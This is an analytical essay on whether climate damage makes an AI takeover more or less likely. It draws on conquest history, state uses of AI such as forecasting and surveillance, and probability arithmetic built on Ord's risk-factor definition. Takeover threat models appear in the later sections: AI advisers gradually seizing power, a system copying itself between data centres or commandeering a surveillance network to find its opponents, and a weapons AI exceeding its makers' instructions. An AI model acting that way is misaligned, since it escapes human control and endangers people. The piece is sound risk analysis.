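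The main objection was that smallpox had already wrecked these societies, so their fall is little evidence of how healthy ones would fare. Kokotajlo at first accepted this and added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. The climate argument depends on that caveat, because if the conquerors would have won anyway, the disasters added little to their chances.

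Kokotajlo and one of his critics, Matthew Barnett, disagreed mainly about how an empire's strength shrinks with its population. Kokotajlo reasoned that an empire that lost nine in ten people to an epidemic would still be far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett replied that such losses also destroy the chain of command, so the survivors are no longer an empire. He also doubted that anyone would develop AI in a society in such disarray. His point about command is reasonable, but deaths on that scale built up over several epidemics and many decades.

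The order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he notes that Cortés had ruled through the captured emperor for several months before smallpox arrived. But an uprising then drove Cortés out of the capital with heavy losses, and the epidemic struck before he returned to besiege it. Smallpox killed the new Aztec ruler as well as leaders of Cortés's allies. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, disputes the historian Francis Brooks's description of the epidemic as "a mild attack of smallpox".

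Local allies mattered at least as much. Cortés's army in the final assault had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, many of them from cities that hated Aztec rule. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's follow-up argued that both American empires were young and very unpopular, and that the Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture. The critic also objected that Kokotajlo relied on William Prescott's nineteenth-century history. That history is still influential enough that Dyck (2024) titled a review of newer books *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*.

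Afonso's campaign involved neither plague nor civil war, so it is Kokotajlo's best evidence that a conqueror can succeed without them. But Afonso took ports, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. The conquistadors also failed more often than Kokotajlo says. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto had horses, steel and, from serving with Pizarro in Peru, the experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive. He led more than 600 men through what is now the southern United States from 1539, and died there without conquering anything.

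### Epidemic and civil war in the Inca empire

The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died of disease around 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa had just won the war when Pizarro reached him in 1532.

Nobody knows whether the disease was smallpox. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the spread of smallpox to the Andes before Pizarro arrived as well documented. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 thin and contradictory.

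In July 2026, geneticists reported smallpox DNA in the bones of two of 13 people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*. The virus had come from Europe, but Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) dates the burials only to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so the remains can't show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro. Early strains may have been fairly mild in Europe, though more dangerous to people with no immunity, according to The New York Times (2026).

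If there was an epidemic, it helped Pizarro mostly by killing the Inca emperor and his heir, which started a civil war. A Spanish king's death in a riding accident could have had the same effect in Spain. A shortage of soldiers mattered much less. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of them camped near the town of Cajamarca, but he entered the town with a largely unarmed escort when Pizarro ambushed him, so more soldiers in the camp would not have helped.

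The Inca civil war gave Pizarro allies among Atahualpa's opponents, and provinces that the Incas had taken by force were already in rebellion. Some of this hostility was much older than the epidemic.

Pizarro also benefited from how well the Inca state still worked. For months, officials kept obeying the captive emperor and delivered the gold and silver he had promised as ransom. The emperor would have been a much less valuable prisoner if Inca society had collapsed. The last Maya kingdom, by contrast, held out until 1697. This supports the view Bales mentions, that concentrated power is easier to seize than scattered power.

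Even so, the conquest continued long after the capture of one man. R. Alan Covey's *Inca apocalypse* (2020) describes how Spanish rule took a lifetime to establish. Many of the deaths also came after the conquest had begun, so they can't explain why the empire was weak in 1532. Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in some 30 years, partly because of forced labour, hunger and violence.

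### Drought and empire, 1876 to 1902

In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), Mike Davis gives the broadest argument that famine makes conquest easier. Droughts linked to El Niño struck much of the tropics and northern China in three waves between 1876 and 1902. Davis writes that famine killed roughly 30 to 60 million people in India, China and Brazil alone, and he blames many of the deaths on colonial policy and the grain trade. He also argues that imperial powers used each drought to take land from people too weak to resist. His examples include Britain's war against the Zulu kingdom in 1879 and Germany's expansion in the Chinese province of Shandong in the late 1890s.

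Although these conquests coincided with famine, other causes came first. The British colonial secretary, Lord Carnarvon, was already planning to unite southern Africa under British rule before the drought of 1877. The Zulus could still fight after the drought. In January 1879, about 20,000 of them destroyed a British column at Isandlwana, and Britain won the war that July only after sending reinforcements. The German navy wanted a Chinese port mainly because other powers had them, and Japan's victory over China in 1895 had shown how weak Chinese forces were.

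Davis's argument fits East Africa better. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, killed most of the herds there in the early 1890s. Frederick Lugard, who was extending British control over Uganda, wrote in 1893 that it had humbled the warlike herding peoples and made British progress easier. The Maasai, whom trading caravans had long feared, also suffered a smallpox epidemic and a war over who would succeed their dead leader. One of the two rivals allied himself with the British, who never had to fight a major war against the Maasai. The loss of the herds helped the British in a way that guns and local allies alone might not have.

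Economic historians have criticised Davis's account of the famines themselves. Davis says Indian railways carried grain away from hungry districts, but Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, found that poor rains killed far fewer people once a railway had reached a district. Tirthankar Roy, in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' or 'Manmade'?* (2016), emphasises officials' poor information more than Davis does, and their ideology less.

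A simpler weakness in the part about conquest is that most of the deaths Davis counts were in India, which Britain already ruled, or in China, which no foreign power conquered in those years. Brazil also remained independent.

### Ethiopia's famine and its victory at Adwa

Ethiopia lost territory to Italy during a famine and defeated the Italians four years after it ended. Rinderpest reached the country in about 1888, reputedly with cattle that the Italian army had imported, and killed perhaps nine in ten of Ethiopia's cattle. Farmers had no oxen for ploughing, and drought and locusts ruined much of what they planted. A common but very rough estimate is that a third of the population had died by 1892.

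Italy had occupied the port of Massawa in 1885, before the famine. When its troops tried to move inland in 1887, an Ethiopian general wiped out a column of about 500 men. In March 1889, Emperor Yohannes IV died in battle against Sudan. Menelik, who ruled the region of Shewa farther south, claimed the throne and signed a treaty that gave Italy part of the northern highlands. He wanted Italian recognition and rifles, and he had little reason to defend land held by his rivals. Italian troops took Asmara that summer almost unopposed, and in 1890 Italy named its new colony Eritrea.

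The famine probably made this advance easier, because a starving countryside could not feed a resisting army. But the emperor's death and Menelik's bargain would explain most of the advance even without the famine. The famine also emptied land that the Italians took and gave to settlers. This was a mistake, because it helped provoke a revolt in 1894 by Bahta Hagos, a local leader who had been on their side.

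Menelik, meanwhile, rebuilt his state. By one account he took up a hoe himself to encourage people to farm without oxen. In 1892 he introduced a tithe to feed his soldiers, who had been living off the peasants. The recovery also relied partly on cattle and land he seized from peoples to the south. On 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, many with modern rifles, defeated fewer than 18,000 troops under Italian command at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, but kept Eritrea.

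Hunger could still have decided the campaign, because Menelik's army had eaten almost everything in the surrounding countryside and would probably have had to leave within days. But the Italian commander was also short of food, and his government was pressing him for a victory, so he attacked.

### Famines that no conquest followed

Kokotajlo and Davis both start with conquests and look back for their causes. Epidemics and famines were so common before the twentieth century that anyone using this method will often find one. A proper test would compare how often conquest followed a famine with how often it happened without one, but records of early famines are too patchy for a reliable count.

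A rough estimate of famine's effect on conquest is possible for Africa. European powers controlled about 10 per cent of the continent in 1870 and about 90 per cent by 1914. If a society had a 90 per cent chance of losing its independence without a famine, a famine could have raised that chance by at most 10 percentage points, though it might also have brought the conquest forward by some years. Only Ethiopia and Liberia stayed independent, and Ethiopia had one of the worst famines.

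Some governments even gained territory during a famine. Between 1876 and 1879, drought and hunger killed roughly 9 to 13 million people in northern China. In the same years, Chinese armies partly funded by foreign loans reconquered Xinjiang, a territory three times the size of France.

Famine and disease can also strike the invader. Edward Bruce, the brother of Scotland's king, landed in Ireland in 1315, just as northern Europe's worst medieval famine was beginning. His army starved and lost much of its local support by plundering, and he died in battle in 1318. A few decades later, according to the English chronicler Henry Knighton, Scots who had gathered to attack plague-stricken England caught the plague themselves.

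But disasters have occasionally given an enemy the chance to take territory. In March 1354 an earthquake brought down the walls of Gallipoli, in the Byzantine empire, and Ottoman troops nearby moved in. The empire had recently been through the plague and a civil war, and the troops were there because one side in that war had hired them.

### How far the comparison fits AI

A disaster helps an attacker most when it doesn't harm the attacker too. Many of the Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, and Lugard's men did not depend on cattle for food. An AI system has a similar advantage, since it can't starve or fall ill. But the Spaniards' steel, horses and ships came from across an ocean, whereas AI needs electricity and chips from the society hit by the disaster.

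The East India Company's rise in Bengal is a closer parallel to a takeover from within. The company was trading there with the local ruler's permission. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, won the battle of Plassey because Mir Jafar, a general on the other side, had agreed to betray his ruler. From 1765 the company collected Bengal's taxes, which paid for an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Like an AI system, it depended on the resources of the society it was taking over. The famine came afterwards, in 1769 and 1770, and killed millions. The company kept collecting taxes by force, but by 1772 it was nearly bankrupt, partly because of a credit crisis in Europe.

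Colonial conquest is a better comparison for AI that comes from abroad. A foreign state or company with advanced AI could offer food and security to a country exhausted by drought in return for its ports or minerals, and would probably find local factions willing to deal, as Pizarro did. Climate damage in that country would make this easier, even if the AI's home country were healthy. People would be in charge at first, so this would be a concentration of human power unless their AI advisers gradually took over, as Kokotajlo imagines. It would happen mainly in countries that train no frontier models, and controlling those countries might add little to anyone's power over the United States or China. But conquered land can be worth more than it first appears, as when silver from Mexico and Peru later helped Spain pay for its wars in Europe.

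## How AI can strengthen states under climate stress

Governments already use AI to forecast floods and monsoons, find people who need aid, select firms for tax audits and identify protesters. If these systems work, a drought or storm should weaken a state less. Most are narrow programs that predict a river's flow or match a face, so they could not seize power themselves. But besides making a country safer, they can give its ruler more power.

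### Flood warnings

High water on a large river takes days to travel downstream, so people downstream can have time to leave. Forecasters traditionally built a model of each river and adjusted it to match gauge readings, but many rivers in poor countries have no gauge. Google's first flood warnings also depended on gauges. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) describes a system for large rivers that needed a gauge's past readings both to train the model and to run it. Forecasting floods on rivers without gauges was still a goal, as was forecasting flash floods, which arrive within hours of a storm.

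In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), Nearing, Cohen and colleagues then extended the method to rivers without gauges. They trained one neural network on thousands of gauged rivers worldwide, using weather data and the slope, soil and other features of the land each river drains. The network learned how different kinds of land turn rain into river flow, so it could make forecasts for rivers that were not in its training data. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). This gives much more warning time, but a forecast as reliable as GloFAS can still miss many floods.

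By late 2024, Google said its free flood forecasts covered 100 countries and 700 million people. People count as covered if a forecast exists for a nearby river, whether or not they would receive a warning and know where to go.

The flood in Derna, Libya, in September 2023 shows what can happen when a government does not act on a warning. Libya had two rival governments at the time. Its weather service warned officials of extreme weather about three days ahead, but residents heard conflicting instructions about whether to leave or stay indoors. Two old dams above the city, both in poor repair, burst at night, and thousands of people died. A better forecast would have helped little unless someone had ordered people out of the valley and they had believed the order.

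Forecasts help more when money and a plan are ready. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh shortly before a severe flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The programme relied on forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and Bangladesh's own forecasts, and did not need AI. If AI made forecasts more reliable, however, agencies would have more time to pay.

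### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

Many Indian farmers depend on a single rainy season of about four months. Seedlings planted after the first rain may die if a long dry spell follows, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the season. The India Meteorological Department forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is of little use for predicting when the rains will start elsewhere.

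In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted local monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers built the forecasts. They defined the start of the rains as the first wet spell not soon followed by a prolonged dry spell. Identifying that date two weeks ahead requires predicting rainfall for about 45 days, which current AI weather models cannot do well. The researchers therefore combined two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with a statistical model of when the rains usually start.

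The statistical model allows for something every farmer can see, which is whether the rains have started yet. The chance that they start next week, if they have not started so far, is

P(start next week) ÷ P(no start before then).

In one region of India, historical records give a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by that date, the chance rises to 42 per cent. These figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in roughly one year in five. In those years, a forecast made on 26 June is useful only if it is more accurate than the 42 per cent estimate, because farmers already know that the rains have not started.

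At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not meet this standard. The combined model did, but the gain was modest. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). One week ahead, the combined model's score was about 15 per cent better than the statistical model's. The improvement shrank with lead time, but some remained at four weeks.

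The 2025 season was a good test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stopped advancing for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early rain in the south as a sign to plant could have lost the seed. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) shows that both AI models predicted the pause from 20 May. But this was one season, and the study also found that AI models in general gave probabilities that were too high.

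The ministry sent farmers probabilities because the right decision depends on what each farmer can afford to lose. Suppose a farmer gains G by planting at the first rain if it continues, and loses L if a dry spell kills the seedlings. Planting early pays on average if the chance of a dry spell is below

G ÷ (G + L).

A farmer who stands to gain 10,000 rupees or lose 40,000 should plant only if the chance of a loss is below 20 per cent. A farmer who stands to gain the same amount but lose only 10,000 should plant whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the first farmer should wait and the second should plant, so a message telling everyone to wait would be wrong for some farmers.

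Agri Times reports that between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers changed their planting decisions, for example by sowing at a different time or choosing another crop. Farmers also change their plans without a forecast, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the share among farmers who got no message. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are better evidence of a forecast's value than harvests are, because a cautious farmer may sensibly choose a hardy crop that yields less in most years. But the share of farmers who changed their plans does not show whether India had more grain, which is what matters for preventing a food crisis.

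India expanded the service in 2026. According to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*, a weekly forecast now covers 3,196 administrative blocks up to four weeks ahead, with an error of four days. But Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, describe smallholders who struggled that summer because the monsoon was late, June's rain was erratic, local advice was weak and few of them had irrigation, which depends on wells and canals that no forecast can replace.

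### Finding people who need aid

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no complete register of them, and it could hardly send officials from house to house. Researchers helped it use satellite images to find the poorest areas. They surveyed a sample of people by phone and trained an algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The algorithm ranked other subscribers by estimated poverty, and the government paid the poorest through their phones.

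J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that the phone method left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the obvious alternative, which was to pay everyone in selected places. If that alternative missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss about 40 to 48. This helps, but many people who needed the money would still get nothing. The researchers also calculated that the phone method would leave out 9 to 35 per cent more poor people than methods based on a full register, which Togo did not have.

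The method did not unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group, but it missed the roughly 15 per cent of households without a mobile phone, which were probably among the poorest. J-PAL also notes that older methods, such as asking villagers who is poorest, may work better when there is time to use them.

Speed matters after a cyclone or a failed harvest, when compiling a new register might take months. But a storm can disrupt the phone data the method needs. If masts are down or people have lost their phones, the worst-hit districts may produce too little data to be identified as poor. An algorithm trained in ordinary times could also underestimate need after a flood, because a shopkeeper who has just lost everything still has the phone records of a fairly prosperous person.

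### Taxes and public services

Governments need tax revenue to pay for relief, and the evidence that technology helps them collect it is stronger for simple software than for AI. For *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) gave some property tax collectors in a Ghanaian municipality tablets with software that helped them find buildings and track bills. These collectors delivered 27 per cent more bills than those without tablets and brought in about twice as much money. Many streets had no names and many houses had no numbers, so finding the right building had been a large part of the job.

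*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the firms to audit and an algorithm that scored each firm's risk chose the rest. The audits chosen by the algorithm were less likely to take place and detected 89 per cent less evasion. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning system would have found only moderately more. The inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the tax records, so a state that replaced them with software could lose revenue.

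AI has worked better where records are good. In a trial in nine départements, French tax officials used AI to compare aerial photographs with property records and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which were worth about €10 million in tax. France could afford to lose that revenue, and Chad has no comparable photographs and property records to search.

The evidence that AI helps with office work is mixed, even in rich countries. In a British trial of an AI assistant with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, participants reported saving 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. The models have improved since then, so the second result may be out of date. If AI can save each person even half an hour a day, and that time goes into useful tasks, a ministry that has lost a few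 staff to flood work could keep up.

Errors can also undo the benefits of AI. The Dutch tax authority used a system that treated foreign nationality as one sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh laws and officials did much of the damage. In a country already short of trust and money, a mistake on this scale after a disaster could turn people against the relief effort.

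### Whether fragile states can use these systems

Cheap forecasts could help poor countries most, because their current forecasts are worse. Masiwal and colleagues report that in some cases a forecast for tomorrow in a low-income country is less accurate than a forecast for next week in a high-income one. Traditional weather models need supercomputers that these countries cannot afford. AI models need far less computing power, and several are free to download, so a small weather service could run one itself.

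But besides the free model, India had decades of rain-gauge records to test the forecasts against, a ministry with farmers' phone numbers, and research institutes that could check the results. In South Sudan, by contrast, fewer than one person in ten has electricity. Somalia lost many of its weather records in the civil war, and a project run by the UN's food agency has long monitored its rivers and issued flood warnings.

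Somalia's arrangement shows that a warning can reach people even where the state hardly functions. Outsiders can run the model, and radio stations or village volunteers can spread the warning. Police, tax offices and food depots are much harder to provide from abroad. AI is therefore likely to save lives in fragile states before it makes their governments noticeably stronger.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

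A service from abroad can stop for reasons unrelated to the country that needs it. Aid agencies used FEWS NET, a famine warning network that the United States funds, to decide where to send food. It went offline in January 2025 when the American government froze foreign aid, and returned months later. Companies also abandon services. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the spread of influenza in more than two dozen countries. It badly overestimated one American flu season, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

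Google's role in India's forecasts is less of a risk. In *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, Graham and Hoyer (2025) write for Google that NeuralGCM powered the forecasts "in part", with the rest supplied by the European model and India's own rainfall records. NeuralGCM is an open model, so the government can keep a copy even if Google loses interest. The government also plans to move to its own systems, according to Agri Times, though a poorer country might never have that option.

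People would die if a flood forecast were lost, but a company that controls the forecast gains little power over an army or a parliament. A government would be in a worse position if it rented a general AI system to run its benefits office or plan its police patrols, because the supplier could then interrupt the work of the state.

### How unrest leads to surveillance

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep order comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. They found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

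Officials might buy more cameras where they expect trouble, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. The economists therefore used the weather as a natural experiment, because people are less likely to gather on a stormy day. Good weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

The study's data on unrest come from news reports, so if officials who buy more cameras also censor more news, some of the fall in protests could be a fall in reporting. The study also covers a state with a large police force that can act on what the cameras find. The technology might be much less effective where officers have not been paid for months.

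Surveillance also benefits the companies that supply it. The firms that won contracts went on to produce more new software, including for commercial customers. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and increases the country's capacity for innovation. A government under climate stress could enter the same cycle if drought or high food prices led to protests. It would become more autocratic and less likely to fall, while its AI industry grew.

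*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest. Uganda, one of the world's poorer countries, bought a camera network from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million, and its police used the cameras to trace people after protests in November 2020. Buying surveillance can be easier for a poor government than building a reliable relief system, because the supplier delivers the cameras, software and training together.

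However, surveillance does not remove the reason for a protest. People who protest because bread has doubled in price will still be hungry after the police clear the square. Rulers also learn from protests which policies are failing. A government that suppresses them early may learn about a food shortage too late, as happened in China's great famine, when local officials exaggerated the harvest and few people dared to contradict them. Facial recognition could therefore make a state look stable for a long time while leaving it less able to deal with a bad year.

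### Four futures for 2045

The journal *AI & Society* has published four fictional scenarios for 2045 that combine different kinds of world government, climate policy and AI. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* summarises them as follows:

| Who governs | Emissions | Development of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and powerful companies | High | Unrestricted |
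| States that share informal norms | Medium | Restrained |
| States bound by formal agreements | Medium | Rapid |
| A world state | Low | Intensive but controlled |

In the first, states have lost most of their influence. A corporation called Neos has taken over parts of the American armed forces and sells places in enclosed, climate-controlled biospheres to people who can pay. Its attempts to alter the climate make the weather elsewhere more volatile, and many people have to move. This is close to the seizure of power that some people fear in a weakened world, though in the story market-driven solutions have undermined the states more than the heat did.

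In the fourth story, an elected body called the Planetary Intelligence Division decides which AI projects go ahead. Earlier crises led governments to ban autonomous weapons in 2035, and most AI infrastructure now supports carbon capture. Both stories have powerful AI, but only the fourth lets citizens vote out the people who direct it.

The two middle scenarios are the most informative for the climate argument. Emissions are about the same in both, but AI development is restrained in one and rapid in the other because countries cooperate differently. This fits Beard and Kemp's view that the same warming can be manageable or catastrophic.

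The scenarios are not evidence that institutions will have these effects, because their combinations of conditions were chosen by hand and are not meant as predictions. For instance, every scenario with high emissions also has weak states, so none shows a hot world with a capable government. The world state also carries a risk, because if one person captured the division that controls all the AI projects, no rival country would be left to resist.

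### Which kinds of strength lower the risk

An AI tool is riskier to give a state if it would still help a ruler whom most people refused to obey. Automated police or surveillance might, which is why such systems matter for AI-enabled coups. A flood forecast would not, because the ruler needs drivers, rescue workers and residents to act on it. By this standard, public forecasts are about the safest way to use AI to strengthen a state. Posting them online also lets a ruler's opponents read them even if he withholds warnings.

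Aid lists are more dangerous because the phone records behind them can show roughly where people sleep and whom they call, as well as whether they are poor. In 2020, the year of Togo's cash payments, Citizen Lab in Toronto reported that someone had targeted Togolese clergy and opposition politicians with spyware sold only to governments. Nobody has shown that the government misused the aid data. But requiring an independent agency to hold such data and delete it after the emergency would preserve most of the benefit and remove much of the temptation to misuse it.

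Tax revenue can pay for food inspectors and AI regulators, or for riot police, so its effect depends on who controls the budget. Some uses of AI strengthen oversight of government spending. Brazilian federal auditors use a program called Alice to search public tenders for signs of fraud or waste, so they can question a contract before the government spends the money. An auditor who had such a tool and was legally independent of the president could also notice a ministry buying drones that only the president's office can control.

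Most of these gains would do little to prevent a takeover by an AI system itself. Better harvests in Bihar, for example, would not help regulators inspect an AI developer in California. AI could reduce the risk more in the countries that build or supply advanced AI, by repairing weak networks or helping a small regulator test models. Street cameras would not detect an AI system copying itself between data centres. They could also increase the danger, because a system that gained control of a national surveillance network could use it to locate its opponents.

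## How large the effect could be

Climate damage could make an AI takeover more likely by weakening the governments that supervise AI, or less likely by ruining the economies that build it. Comparing them requires expressing both effects as changes in the probability of a takeover. Nobody has measured those changes, but simple arithmetic shows which guesses determine the size and direction of the net effect.

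### Ord's definition of a risk factor

Ord gives a formal definition of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020). Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the intensity of some factor, such as the number of degrees of warming. The factor's contribution to existential risk is

P(X | f at its expected level) − P(X | f at its lowest achievable level).

If the difference is positive, the factor is a risk factor, and the difference is how much total risk would fall if people reduced the factor to its minimum. This puts risk factors in the same unit as risks, so one can compare climate change with an asteroid.

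The definition includes only damage that people can still prevent. The lowest achievable level of climate change is above zero because the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. The definition also accounts for how likely the damage is, so a catastrophe that would wreck every government but almost certainly won't happen may contribute less than a milder one that probably will.

### A worked example

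The definition becomes simpler if severe weakening of governments by climate damage either happens or doesn't. Write C for such weakening and T for an AI takeover this century. The overall probability of a takeover is a weighted average of two worlds:

P(T) = P(C) × P(T | C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(T | not C).

Subtracting P(T | not C), the probability in a world without the weakening, leaves the part that climate damage adds:

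added risk = P(C) × [P(T | C) − P(T | not C)].

Suppose climate change has a 5 per cent chance of weakening governments, and weak governments would raise the risk of an AI takeover from 5 to 6 per cent. The added risk would be 5 per cent of one percentage point, which is 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000.

All three inputs are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Using that as the starting risk doubles the added risk to 1 in 1,000. A mild effect can also matter as much as a severe one if it is likely enough. If the weakening had a 50 per cent chance of happening and raised a 5 per cent risk by only a fiftieth, it would again add 0.05 percentage points.

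So far the example assumes that dangerous AI is equally likely to exist in both worlds. If the damage also halves the chance that it exists, the risk in the damaged world is 5 per cent × 1.2 × 0.5, or 3 per cent. That is two points lower than in the undamaged world, so the added risk is minus 0.1 points. Climate damage then makes a takeover less likely, by twice as much as it raised the risk in the first version.

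The general rule needs three more letters. Let b be the risk of a takeover without the damage. Let a be the number by which the damage multiplies the chance that dangerous AI exists, and v the number by which it multiplies the chance of a takeover if such AI does exist. Then

added risk = P(C) × b × (a × v − 1).

The result is positive only if a × v is greater than 1. If weak governments raise the danger by a fifth, the result turns negative when the chance of dangerous AI falls by more than a sixth. If they double the danger, that chance has to fall by more than half.

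The sign of the effect depends only on a and v. Two people who agree on those will agree on whether climate damage makes a takeover more likely, even if they disagree about how likely collapse is (P(C)) and how dangerous AI is (b).

The more likely someone already thinks an AI takeover is, the less climate damage can raise their estimate, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Someone who thinks that advanced AI, once it exists, has a 90 per cent chance of taking over cannot think that climate damage would multiply that chance (the factor v) by more than about 1.11. On that view, damage that cut the chance of dangerous AI being built by more than a tenth would reduce the overall risk, however badly it weakened governments.

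Part of the reduction may be just a delay, though, because T covers only this century. A society that loses its chip factories in 2070 might rebuild them by 2150 and face the same danger then. The delay would help if people used it to learn how to control AI, but survivors short of food and electricity would probably not do much of that research.

### Four levels of damage

Using a single C means treating very different disasters as one event. Beard and Kemp recommend thinking through complete scenarios, and the types of collapse that Steel and colleagues describe are convenient for this. The table gives invented numbers for four situations, again with a starting risk of 5 per cent. The situations are alternatives, so at most one of them happens.

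| Situation | Chance | a | v | a × v | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several poor states collapse | 20% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Long strain on states that build or supply AI | 10% | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.09 | +0.046 |
| Broken world | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Global collapse | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | −0.005 |

The possibility of climate-driven collapse adds about 0.03 percentage points in total to the chance of an AI takeover, or roughly 1 in 3,000. The collapse of poor states adds little because those states do not supervise frontier AI developers. Global collapse would leave safeguards much weaker, but it would also make chips hard to obtain, and it is unlikely.

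Most of the total comes from the second row, which involves no collapse and is the least certain. If years of floods and tight budgets in rich countries raised the danger by 5 per cent instead of 15, that row would fall to almost zero and the total would become about minus 0.02 points. The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether strain worsens functioning governments' supervision of AI slightly or noticeably. Experience doesn't settle this, because political choice has so far affected such governments' oversight more than any disaster has.

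The table also leaves out timing. If the dangerous period of AI ends before the damage starts, as the shorter AI forecasts suggest, a and v are both 1 and the damage does not change the risk of takeover. If AI already exists when the damage starts, a stays close to 1 for some years, so the result depends more on v. If the damage comes first, both numbers can move further from 1, so the damage could raise or lower the risk by more.

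Formal studies of interacting risks have not yet produced better numbers. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, projects 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 across five scenarios. It considers AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets together, and explores what could happen if shocks multiply one another's effects. Such scenarios can show what follows from an assumption, but not how likely the assumption is to be true.

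The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the research institute RAND wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers both AI and rapid, severe climate change. It names interactions among hazards as one influence on total risk, along with the pace of technological change and the quality of global governance. It does not estimate how much climate damage would add to the danger from AI.

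### Ren's estimate

Ren is one of the few people to have put a number on the multiplier. He published his case for climate resilience on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He argued that climate change would cause instability and political extremism, and that these would speed up work on lethal autonomous weapons, making a catastrophe with AI more likely. He thought the worst danger was an AI system that was built to kill an enemy population and took its instructions further than its makers intended.

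He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say climate change multiplied existential risks by at least ten, but that the figure needed proper calculation. A commenter pointed out that this made climate change about ninety times as important as great-power war, which Ord's book had supposedly said would raise total existential risk by 10 per cent. The commenter argued that for climate change to have such an effect, its damage would have to outweigh all the economic growth expected over the next century or so. Even 6°C of warming could not plausibly multiply the risk from AI by ten.

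Ren withdrew the guess. He said he had been thinking of risks such as nuclear war, which might rise from 0.1–1 per cent to 1–10 per cent. He agreed that it would be ridiculous to multiply a 10 per cent risk from AI by ten. He edited the post to call a 10 per cent increase in total existential risk a fair estimate, citing Ord's figure for war.

Ord's estimate differs slightly from that figure. He asked how much of the existential risk of the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, and guessed about a tenth. His guess already allows for the fair chance that no such war happens, so an actual war would raise the risk by more than a tenth. Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6. A tenth of that is about 1.7 percentage points, so a century without great-power war would have a risk of 15 per cent. If the chance of such a war is, say, one in three,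 the risk in a century with one would have to be 20 per cent, a third higher than in a century without one.

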